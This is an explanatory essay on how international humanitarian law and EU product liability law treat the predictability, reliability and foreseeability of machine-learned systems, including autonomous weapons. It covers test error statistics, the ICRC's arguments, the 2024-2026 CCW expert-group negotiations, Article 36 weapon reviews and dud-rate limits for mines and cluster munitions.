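# Predictability, reliability and foreseeability in law, and what machine learning tests can show

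## The two bodies of law and the learned system

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits the effects of armed conflict for humanitarian reasons. It protects people who are not fighting, or who have stopped fighting, and restricts the weapons and tactics that fighters may use. Product safety law covers products that people buy and use, such as cars, lawnmowers, medical devices and software. The two bodies of law developed separately, but both now apply to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data and not from rules that an engineer wrote. Both also contain requirements that depend on what such a system will do next.

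### Weapons and attacks

The law of armed conflict binds every party to a conflict equally, whether it is a government or a non-state armed group, and whoever started the war. Its core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. All 196 states have ratified them, according to *Frequently asked questions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that works to promote and strengthen this law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains many of the rules on attacks in wars between states, has 174 parties. Customary law, which the ICRC's *What is International Humanitarian Law?* describes as a general practice accepted as law, fills gaps where no treaty applies.

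Some of the rules concern weapons. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must carry out a legal review of whether the law would forbid its use. Other rules concern attacks, whatever the weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives (distinction). The civilian harm they expect to cause must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise that harm (precaution).

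The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use, while an attack must be lawful in its own specific circumstances. A missile that homes in on radar signals might be a lawful weapon because navies can fire it at warships on the open sea, but a commander who fires it at a radar beside a crowded market may still commit an unlawful attack.

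An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI. A landmine, for example, is an autonomous weapon under this definition. Unlike users of other weapons, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike, and so has to judge in advance a range of strikes that may or may not happen. The ICRC's readings of the law are influential but do not bind states, and opinions still differ on basic points, such as when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins.

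### Regulation before sale, liability after harm

Two bodies of law apply to a robot lawnmower that uses a camera and a learned system to tell grass from feet. Product safety regulation sets conditions that the manufacturer must meet before the first mower goes on sale, and the authorities can order a recall if the mower later proves dangerous. Both can happen before anyone is injured. Product liability applies once someone has been injured, and it decides whether that person receives compensation and from whom.

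The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is a liability law that expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that European or national law requires.

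That last phrase ties liability to regulation. If a claimant shows that the mower failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court must presume a defect, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. A manufacturer that met every requirement, with test results that satisfied the regulator, can still lose in court, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than the regulations require. The directive exempts a manufacturer for legal compliance only if obeying the rules caused the defect.

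### Training, testing and the error rate

Engineers build a conventional control system by writing rules. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the example of air defence software that fires when an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain trajectory. For the lawnmower's camera, developers collect photographs and label each one "foot" or "no foot" instead of writing such a rule. These labelled photographs are the training set. A program runs the model on them, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes. After many rounds, the developers usually freeze the numbers and put the system into use. Some systems keep learning in use, which makes them even harder to predict.

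The finished model contains no written rule, such as "stop for feet", that an engineer could trace to work out what it will do with a new photograph, so most of the evidence about its behaviour comes from testing. Testing it on the training photographs would prove little, since the model may have memorised them. Developers therefore hold back a separate collection, the test set, and count the mistakes there. If the mower gets 200 out of 10,000 test photographs wrong, its error rate is 2%.

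What does that 2% describe? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the error that a tester measures from the error that the tester would like to know. Write f for the model, xᵢ for a test photograph and yᵢ for its correct label, and let ℓ equal 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The empirical error on n photographs is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is just the 2%. The expected error is

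R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average over the whole population of photographs from which the test photographs came. It is the figure that would emerge if the test could go on for ever. Nobody observes it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow a tester to treat the empirical error as an estimate of it. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, an assumption that statisticians shorten to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. And there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do, but the margin of error may then grow.

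Test cases can easily lack independence without anyone noticing. Suppose the 10,000 photographs are frames from 100 garden videos, and frames from the same video are so alike that the mower gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent cases. The typical chance error in a measured rate of 2% grows tenfold, from about 0.14 to about 1.4 percentage points, which makes the measurement rather imprecise.

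The other half of the assumption is that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases. When the mix differs, which is called distribution shift, the measured error no longer represents the error to expect in use, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites language models that reached 95% in evaluation but 34% in deployment. Sometimes the system itself changes the mix. The textbook gives the example of a program that predicts network congestion. Once operators use its predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true. In war, people change the mix on purpose. The ICRC expects an adversary to try constantly to fool a weapon's sensors.

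A test set that nobody trained on may still be less fresh than it looks, because a developer can keep the test questions out of the training data but train on the sources of those questions. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) concludes that trust in the freshness of test sets is increasingly hard to justify.

### Predictability, reliability and foreseeability

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. Reliability is how often the system does what its makers intend under stated conditions. The ICRC separates the two, though people often use the words interchangeably. It also distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which means knowing the process by which the system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which means knowing the outcome. A landmine may be very reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense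 because it is known to go off when enough weight presses on it. It is unpredictable in the broad sense because the person who lays it cannot say who will step on it, or when.

Suppose one self-driving system always fails in fog and never fails otherwise. If 5% of journeys are foggy, it fails on 5% of journeys. It is completely unreliable in fog, but it is also perfectly predictable. Anyone who knows about the problem can tell from the weather whether the system will fail, and an owner who leaves the car at home on foggy days will have no failures. Suppose a second system fails on one journey in a million, for no known reason. Its error rate is 50,000 times lower, and a person who always predicts a safe arrival will nearly always be right, but nobody can predict which journey will fail. A fleet that makes ten million journeys should expect about ten failures, and its operator knows of no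 conditions to avoid that would prevent them.

Average performance doesn't show how predictable a system is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. How winding the road is predicts success quite well for one system, and fog does so for another. Two more require both factors, and in the remaining two the pattern is hard to find, if there is one. The paper argues that the more predictable system is better, all else being equal, because people can choose when to use it.

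Repeating the same task many times brings out part of the difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did so with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Consider an agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Its accuracy is 90% and its average consistency is 1. An agent that solves every task nine times in ten also has an accuracy of 90%, but its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy had risen a good deal over that period, while agents able to solve a task still often failed to solve it every time. (Their vocabulary is different. They use "reliability"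 as the umbrella term, and "predictability" for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.)

Foreseeability is a standard for people, not a property of machines. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in a given position would have expected that kind of harm. The manufacturer of the one-in-a-million car cannot predict any single crash but can foresee that a large fleet will have some. With the fog-blind car, an engineer who has seen the test results can foresee a crash in fog, while a buyer who was never told about them may not. An engineer who never tested in fog could not have predicted the failure, but a court might well find that a reasonable engineer would have tested. For liability, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. This test is much stricter than asking what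 a reasonable person would have expected.

### Four questions for a legal test

Any legal test that depends on prediction leaves open who must know, when, about which set of cases, and with what certainty.

The person who must know may be the official who reviews a weapon, the commander who activates it or the manufacturer who sells a product. Sometimes the test does not depend on any particular person's knowledge. The European Union's directive exempts a manufacturer if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, regardless of what that manufacturer knew. Whose knowledge counts matters more for learned systems than for most machines. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) observe in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that such systems make errors that look nonsensical to people but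 are predictable given how the systems work. A statistician may know a system's failure rate while the soldier next to it does not know what to expect.

The date of assessment matters because both the machine and the state of knowledge change. In the ICRC's view, a commander must assess an autonomous weapon's possible strikes when activating it, because no human makes an assessment between activation and strike. In European product liability, the relevant date is normally when the product went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, for instance through software updates, the relevant date is when that control ended.

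The law describes the set of cases with phrases such as the "normal or expected circumstances" of a weapon's use or the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a product, while a test covers whatever cases the testers collected. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of use as part of the claim, not as a qualification to add later. It gives the example of self-driving cars, where a result from certain roads, places and weather supports a conclusion about those conditions, and any wider conclusion needs more evidence.

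Legal language and test results differ most over certainty. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Neither "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" nor the ICRC's demand that users ensure the lawfulness of "any and all possible strikes" contains a number. One number would not be enough anyway, because somebody has to decide both how often the system may fail and how sure the tester must be that it fails no more often than that. The ICRC raised this difficulty in 2019, asking how anyone can be certain that a self-driving car has reached a required 99.9% accuracy in recognising pedestrians when that figure is only ever an estimate.

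From here on, certifying a system means supporting a stated claim about its future behaviour, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. It does not mean granting an official stamp, although an authority may grant one on the basis of such a claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement and a set of assumptions yield an inference. For the lawnmower, the measurement is 200 mistakes in 10,000 photographs. The assumptions are that the system was not trained on those photographs, and that they are independent draws from the same mix of gardens, seasons and feet that the mower will meet. The inference, with 95% confidence, is that the system errs on no more than 2.3% of photographs from that mix. If all the photographs showed dry lawns in July, the calculation would give the same figure, but it would not support any claim about a wet lawn in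 November.

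## Predictability in the law of weapons

Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ban covers weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A crude long-range rocket may be accurate enough to hit a city but not a chosen factory inside it. An attacker could release a contagious germ in an enemy barracks, infecting only soldiers at first, but could not limit its effects, because the soldiers would then infect their families.

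The ban applies to the weapon itself, so states check weapons against it in a legal review, before anyone has chosen a target. A separate rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which a soldier can carry out with an ordinary rifle.

### How lawyers infer the requirement

The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I do not explicitly require weapons to be predictable. Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits attacks using means of combat that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit. The Protocol's proportionality rule comes closest to mentioning prediction, since it refers to "expected" civilian harm and "anticipated" military advantage. These words describe what a person thinks before attacking rather than a property of the weapon.

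Lawyers infer the requirement from these rules. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security did so at intergovernmental talks in Geneva in September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, they accepted that predictability is not a separate legal requirement but regarded it as an implicit operational necessity. Commanders cannot weigh the civilian harm of an attack, or take precautions against it, unless they can foresee the attack's effects. Similar reasoning applies to the ban on indiscriminate weapons, because a person who cannot tell what a weapon will hit can hardly direct it at a target.

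The inference establishes that users need some ability to foresee a weapon's effects, but the treaties are much less clear about how much of this ability they need and what kind.

### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC takes the inference furthest, in the position paper on autonomous weapons that it published in October 2025 and later reissued with a summary. Part of the paper concerns systems that go on learning after activation, and complex swarms, which are groups of weapons that coordinate with each other. A swarm may show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from the interaction of its members and that nobody programmed into any one of them. The argument runs as follows:

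- To direct a weapon at a military objective, or to limit its effects, a commander must be able to reasonably anticipate those effects.
- A commander who knows only a probability distribution (the possible outcomes, with the chance of each) cannot reasonably anticipate the effects.
- For some learning systems and swarms, a probability distribution is all that anyone can offer.
- Such weapons are therefore likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

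The ICRC hedges the conclusion with "likely", and writes in its summary only that a lack of control over the effects "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate. It is firmer about opaque systems, and considers using a weapon tantamount to blind firing if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do.

Few people would dispute that directing a weapon requires anticipating its effects, but the remark about blind firing treats understanding and explaining as necessary too. A soldier can aim a rifle well without understanding ballistics, because long experience has shown where the bullets go. Using an opaque system whose results are equally well known would not be blind firing either. The ICRC's best answer is that understanding the mechanism helps people judge whether past results will carry over to a new place. Understanding is therefore useful evidence, but not a condition for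 directing a weapon.

### Artillery as a test case

The claim that a probability distribution is not enough looks doubtful when one applies it to artillery. Gunners cannot say where a given shell will land. Wind, barrel wear and small differences between propellant charges scatter the shells around the aim point. The usual measure of this scatter is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of the shells fall. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, centred on the aim point and equal in every direction, the share of shells that land more than r metres away is

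2^(−(r/CEP)²).

Take a howitzer with a CEP of 100 metres. One shell in 16 lands more than 200 metres from the aim point, one in 512 more than 300 metres away, and one in 65,536 more than 400 metres away. A battery that fires 100 shells has about an 18% chance of putting at least one of them beyond 300 metres. (Real scatter is usually longer along the line of fire than across it, which complicates the formula but doesn't affect the argument.)

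Gunners have only a probability distribution for where a shell will land, yet states do not treat ordinary artillery as indiscriminate by nature. Firing it into a town may well be an indiscriminate attack, but that depends on how the weapon is used. Taken literally, the ICRC's premise would make most guns unlawful. It would do the same to every weapon that contains a learned system, even one whose developers froze it before testing, because a learned system's error rate is also an estimate of a probability. The ICRC does not say this, and it describes existing autonomous missile defences without suggesting that they are unlawful.

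The best reply is that a howitzer's distribution covers only how far from the chosen objective the shell falls, while an autonomous weapon's also covers which object it strikes. The ICRC lists what an autonomous weapon's performance depends on. The target profile, the general description that triggers a strike, must fit the legal definition of a military objective. The sensor must detect the right features, the software or fuse must respond to them correctly, and the strike must land accurately. With a howitzer, people settle everything on this list except where the shell lands. The user of an autonomous weapon is also unsure which object it will select, and that object may be a farmer's truck at the far end of the search area.

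Because the risk falls off with distance at a known rate, gunners can also draw a ring of 400 metres on a map, look at what is inside it, and move the aim point or hold their fire. By contrast, a weapon might search an area for military trucks and wrongly select 1% of the civilian trucks it encounters. The expected number of wrong selections is 0.03 if it encounters three civilian trucks and 3 if it encounters 300, so the commander needs to know the traffic as well as the error rate.

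The mistakes may also occur together. If all 300 trucks are the same model and the system misreads either all or none, the same 1% could mean a 99% chance of no wrong selections and a 1% chance of 300. Shells can also share an error, since bad wind data will shift the whole pattern, but an observer can often see the shift and correct the next round.

The distributions also differ in how well people know them. An army knows a howitzer's scatter from physics and many test firings, and the same physics applies in battle. The distributions the ICRC describes are "tied to anticipated environmental inputs", but an enemy has good reason to supply inputs that nobody anticipated.

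This reply supports a narrower version of the argument. A probability distribution can be enough if it describes what happens around a chosen objective, if there is good reason to believe it holds where the weapon is used, and if the commander can act on it to limit the harm. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea may meet these conditions even if it contains a frozen learned system, and more testing could help show that it does.

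More testing would help much less with a weapon that keeps learning after activation, because the version tested may no longer exist when the weapon strikes. Testers could let many copies learn and then examine the results, but the copies would learn only from experiences the testers had thought of. Swarms are an intermediate case. Testers can run the same swarm many times, but ten members form 45 pairs that might interact and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups.

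The history of landmines is another reason not to read the ban too broadly. States first restricted anti-personnel mines and later adopted a treaty that prohibits them completely, which the ICRC cites as a model for regulating autonomous weapons. If the general ban already covered every weapon whose user cannot name the victim, that treaty would have been largely unnecessary, and anti-vehicle mines would also be unlawful. This argument is not conclusive, since states sometimes write treaties to spell out what the law already forbids. The ICRC wants such a treaty for autonomous weapons, one that prohibits designs whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

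### Several kinds of predictability

Some of the disagreement comes from using "predictability" to mean different things. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2020, separates three senses of the word. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as it did in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions. The third sense is how well people can anticipate the effects of using the system.

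A drone that maps unknown tunnels by itself may perform as well as it did in tests, but its operators cannot predict which way it will turn because they do not know what is down there. They may still be quite sure of its effects: it will produce a map and injure no one. The howitzer scatters its shells consistently, and although the exact point where each shell lands is unpredictable, the effects are predictable to within a few hundred metres.

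The ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns effects, but tests mostly measure technical predictability. Battlefield effects therefore have to be inferred from consistent test performance, and the inference can be wrong even if the weapon works exactly as it did in the tests. For example, a weapon that wrongly selects 1% of civilian trucks is technically predictable if that rate stays constant. But a commander who does not know whether the area contains three trucks or 300 still cannot anticipate the weapon's effects on civilians.

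In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), Kate Devitt concentrates instead on whether people can justify their actions under uncertainty. On that approach, predictability is the wrong thing to aim for. Soldiers have always acted without knowing the outcome, and what matters is whether they had good evidence, gave it the right weight and acted competently. This is a strong objection to any demand for certainty, but a weaker one to the narrower version of the ICRC's argument. Commanders need grounds for their beliefs about a weapon's effects before those beliefs can justify their actions, and such grounds are a large part of what people mean by predictability.

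*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a related proposal, to assess whether a system is reliable for a given task and user. Such assessments are less likely to support blanket conclusions about a weapon, and a finding that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature is a blanket conclusion. This suggests that the ban on such weapons will apply only in extreme cases, and that the rules on attacks will govern most cases.

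### From "predictable" to "anticipated" and back

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. A Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group had to decide by consensus, which gave every state considerable power over individual words.

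An earlier draft required lethal autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025 contains none of these four terms. It prohibits the use of such weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of their use. Under a further provision, states are to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the targets, duration and area. All of this was provisional, pending agreement on the whole text.

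The December wording replaces "predictable" with "anticipated", which makes it clearer whose knowledge counts, because anticipating is something that people do. It also refers to the circumstances of use, which brings the question closer to the rules on attacks. Under this wording, a weapon could pass in an empty desert and fail in a suburb without being indiscriminate by nature.

Under a separate part of the December text on learning after activation, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This part does not mention predictability. It would meet only some of the ICRC's concern, because a system might keep to its assigned area and time limit while gradually changing what it recognises as a tank.

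The four terms appeared again in a draft report of July 2026, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes. The draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and it kept the December prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC considers that the two paragraphs together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The United States wanted the prohibition left out. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation called the paragraph unclear and duplicative, and opposed creating a new prohibition where existing ones already apply.

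### The dispute over "adequately"

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. For that session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed removing "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous. His proposal also extended the predictability requirement from a weapon's operation to its effects. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" back. Singapore's delegation noted that several others, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability the text required.

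"Predictable" is hard to apply without an adverb such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", because a strict reading excludes even the howitzer and a loose one excludes almost nothing. With an adverb, somebody has to say what the predictability must be adequate for. Australia proposed that a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within the law. This gives the requirement a purpose but doesn't set a threshold. If testers establish, with 95% confidence, that a weapon misidentifies no more than 1% of civilian trucks, they still can't determine from "adequately" or "sufficiently" whether it passes.

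Russia's delegation raised a more basic objection: it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant, or how anyone would apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions. Pakistan's delegation explained predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability by their purpose. Before using a weapon, it said, people must judge whether the effects will be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability), and their judgement is useful only if the weapon then consistently behaves that way (reliability). Traceability and explainability matter afterwards, when investigators try to find out what happened and who was responsible.

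The British delegation told the group that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. For example, it said that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing how an AI system arrived at an output, not to finding the person accountable for the weapon. The United Kingdom also proposed putting "sufficiently" before "predictable". The two positions are consistent, because a legal text can borrow a technical term. But its drafters then need to decide what the term requires, or each state's lawyers and engineers will decide for themselves.

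Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute suggested avoiding the problem by writing the substance of each notion into the provisions where it matters, instead of relying on four labels in one paragraph. In their view, the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate already expresses predictability. If the group had followed this advice, it could have dropped the word "predictability" and kept most of the requirement.

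### The September report and the November decision

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft, which kept the disputed paragraph and added explanations of what the terms required, according to the United Nations transcript. It also slightly changed the paragraph's opening so that states would have to ensure only that people *can* understand a weapon, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. Chile's delegation regretted that explainability no longer had the same status as the other notions, according to another United Nations transcript.

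The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The chair described the outcome to a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the chair's summary, the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This standard is modest, because a manufacturer's engineers may be able to understand a weapon that the commander who activates it does not. Austria's delegation complained at the same meeting that a few states had pushed through deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

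The report's definition of the weapons complicates prediction because it covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, processors and launchers, the combination that does this may change with the circumstances and may be impossible to determine in advance. Testers therefore first have to decide which combinations to test.

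Not all states accepted that the report changes the law. Shortly before its adoption, Türkiye's delegation put on record its understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, it expressly included the paragraph on anticipating and limiting effects among those that only reflect existing duties. On that reading, lawyers still have to infer any requirement of predictability from the older rules, regardless of the report's wording.

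Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, reviews the debate in a forthcoming article. The abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), states that the group repeatedly considered "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it, and that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term. Liivoja's arguments for a predictability standard are that it has roots in existing humanitarian law and that predictability could be assessed technically. The arguments against it are that the term is vague, criteria are difficult to set in advance, predictability is hard to separate from reliability and the other notions, and being unpredictable to an enemy has military value.

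A weapon's user may know things that the enemy does not, so the point about the enemy is less damaging than it sounds. But the point gives armies a reason to keep test results secret, which makes it harder for others to check a claim that a weapon is predictable. Liivoja concludes that a future instrument should spell out what predictability requires.

The Convention's Review Conference took up the report in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". After five days of talks, the conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The decision leaves the instrument's legal status open. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should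 be binding.

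## Reliability and the legal review of new weapons

Most states must already check new weapons before using them, whatever a future instrument on autonomous weapons may add. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Article 36 does not mention reliability, but reviewers can hardly judge whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully without knowing how often it fails, and in what way.

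### How a review works

States can organise their reviews as they like. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a standing committee, a temporary committee or a single official may carry out the review. Even a commander in the field could do it, but could hardly review a complex AI system, because few commanders have access to the engineers they would need.

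The duty to review a weapon begins when a state studies it and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. An early review can be brief because there is little to examine. A state that buys a finished weapon must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's approval. Manufacturers may exaggerate a weapon's accuracy, and the buyer may plan to use it in ways the seller never considered. A material change to the weapon calls for a new review.

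Reviewers first ask whether Article 36 covers the item. The article also covers "means" of warfare, which include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan thinks these include Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected militants as potential targets for human analysts to check, but not software that only helps aircraft navigate. Reviewers then look for a rule that specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers. If they find none, they turn to general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering. They must apply all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law, so two states can properly reach different conclusions about the same weapon. They assess the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible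 misuse.

The evidence in a weapons review includes test results, computer models, ballistics data, technical specifications, and medical and environmental studies. If the weapon uses AI, reviewers also need to understand how the developers trained the system. Reviewers must understand the engineers' evidence well enough to draw a legal conclusion from it, though they do not have to be engineers themselves.

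Reviewers can also approve a weapon on conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the conditions in which it did well. This is probably the best use a reviewer can make of test results, because it limits the conditions of use instead of trying to predict them. It works only if soldiers can recognise those conditions. They can see that it is raining, but they may not notice that the vehicle's image recognition would mistake the local farmers' clothes for a uniform.

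### Reviewing a learned system

Buchan describes four difficulties with AI. Developers often cannot explain why a system acts as it does, its training data may be incomplete or biased, it may keep learning in use, and an enemy may tamper with it or deceive it, for instance by making it mistake a school bus for a military transport. The engineers must still satisfy the reviewer. If they cannot, the reviewer may limit the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, require constant human control, or refuse approval.

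On the first difficulty, Buchan warns that without a technical explanation a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Testers can easily rule out chance, since a system that guessed between two equally likely answers would get 100 independent cases right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The greater danger is that the system has learned a shortcut. If every combatant in the test photographs carries a rifle and no civilian does, a system that only recognises rifles will score 100%, and may then shoot a shepherd who carries one to guard against wolves. Thousands more pictures of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a few dozen photographs of armed shepherds probably would. An explanation of how the system works is valuable mainly because testers can use it to decide which cases to add.

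The ICRC cites a 2021 draft from the Geneva talks under which reviewers should have "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects in its normal or expected uses. The phrase leaves open how much confidence is sufficient, much as "adequately predictable" leaves open how predictable a weapon must be. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders rarely learn how much evidence a reviewer accepted as sufficient.

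### States outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, and according to Buchan they are the only non-parties known to review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not recognise a customary obligation to conduct them. The American policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare, so it would require a review of a separate targeting aid like Lavender only if officials regarded the aid as part of a weapon system.

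The ICRC maintains that every state must review its weapons, because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan accepts a narrower duty. A state must review a weapon before fielding it, but the review need only test compliance with humanitarian law and need not start when the state first studies the weapon. Compliance with the duty to review may be the wider problem. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, although the Protocol binds 174. A few others may conduct them in secret.

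### Failure rates for mines and cluster munitions

Weapons law has occasionally set numerical reliability requirements. The Technical Annex to the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets them for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to mines that soldiers lay by other means outside marked areas.

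Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines. As many as 1,000 may still be intact on day 30, but no more than 10 may still work on day 120. If all 1,000 are intact, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. Testing the back-up on new mines wouldn't fully establish this, because whatever stopped a mine from destroying itself, such as extreme cold, may also affect the back-up. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 mines still works on day 120 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

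In 2008 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made it national policy to limit duds from cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets. He ordered that after 2018 American forces use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded across the intended range of operational environments. One launcher load of 12 M26 rockets scatters 7,728 bomblets, so even a 1% failure rate would leave about 77 unexploded bomblets on the ground.

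The limit never took full effect. In November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy with one that let commanders keep approving older munitions and set no new deadline. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that, according to the Pentagon, had a dud rate of no more than 2.35%.

The states that joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions regulated design instead of setting a dud rate. A munition is exempt from the ban if, among other things, it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. An inspector can check for these features by examining the munition, but a dud rate is harder to check because it depends on where the submunitions land. No more than a few per cent of Israeli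 M85 submunitions failed in tests, but Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern estimated in 2007 that about 10% of those used in southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed.

### What a number for target selection would count

No comparable limit exists for target selection, even for mines. The 120-day rule limits how long a mine stays dangerous, not who steps on it in the meantime, so a mine that kills a child on day five has not failed under the rule. This also makes the rule easy to apply, at least in principle, because testers can check whether a mine still works on day 120 without knowing anything about the people nearby.

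Setting a limit on wrong target selections would first require defining a wrong selection. If a weapon strikes a civilian truck, it has clearly made a mistake. If it overlooks a tank, the failure may matter militarily, but nobody has broken the law of war. If it correctly identifies a tank but fires while thirty refugees are walking past, the attack may still be unlawful. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage beyond what the law of war permits. Testers cannot count such events from sensor records alone, because each one requires a legal judgement on which competent lawyers may disagree.

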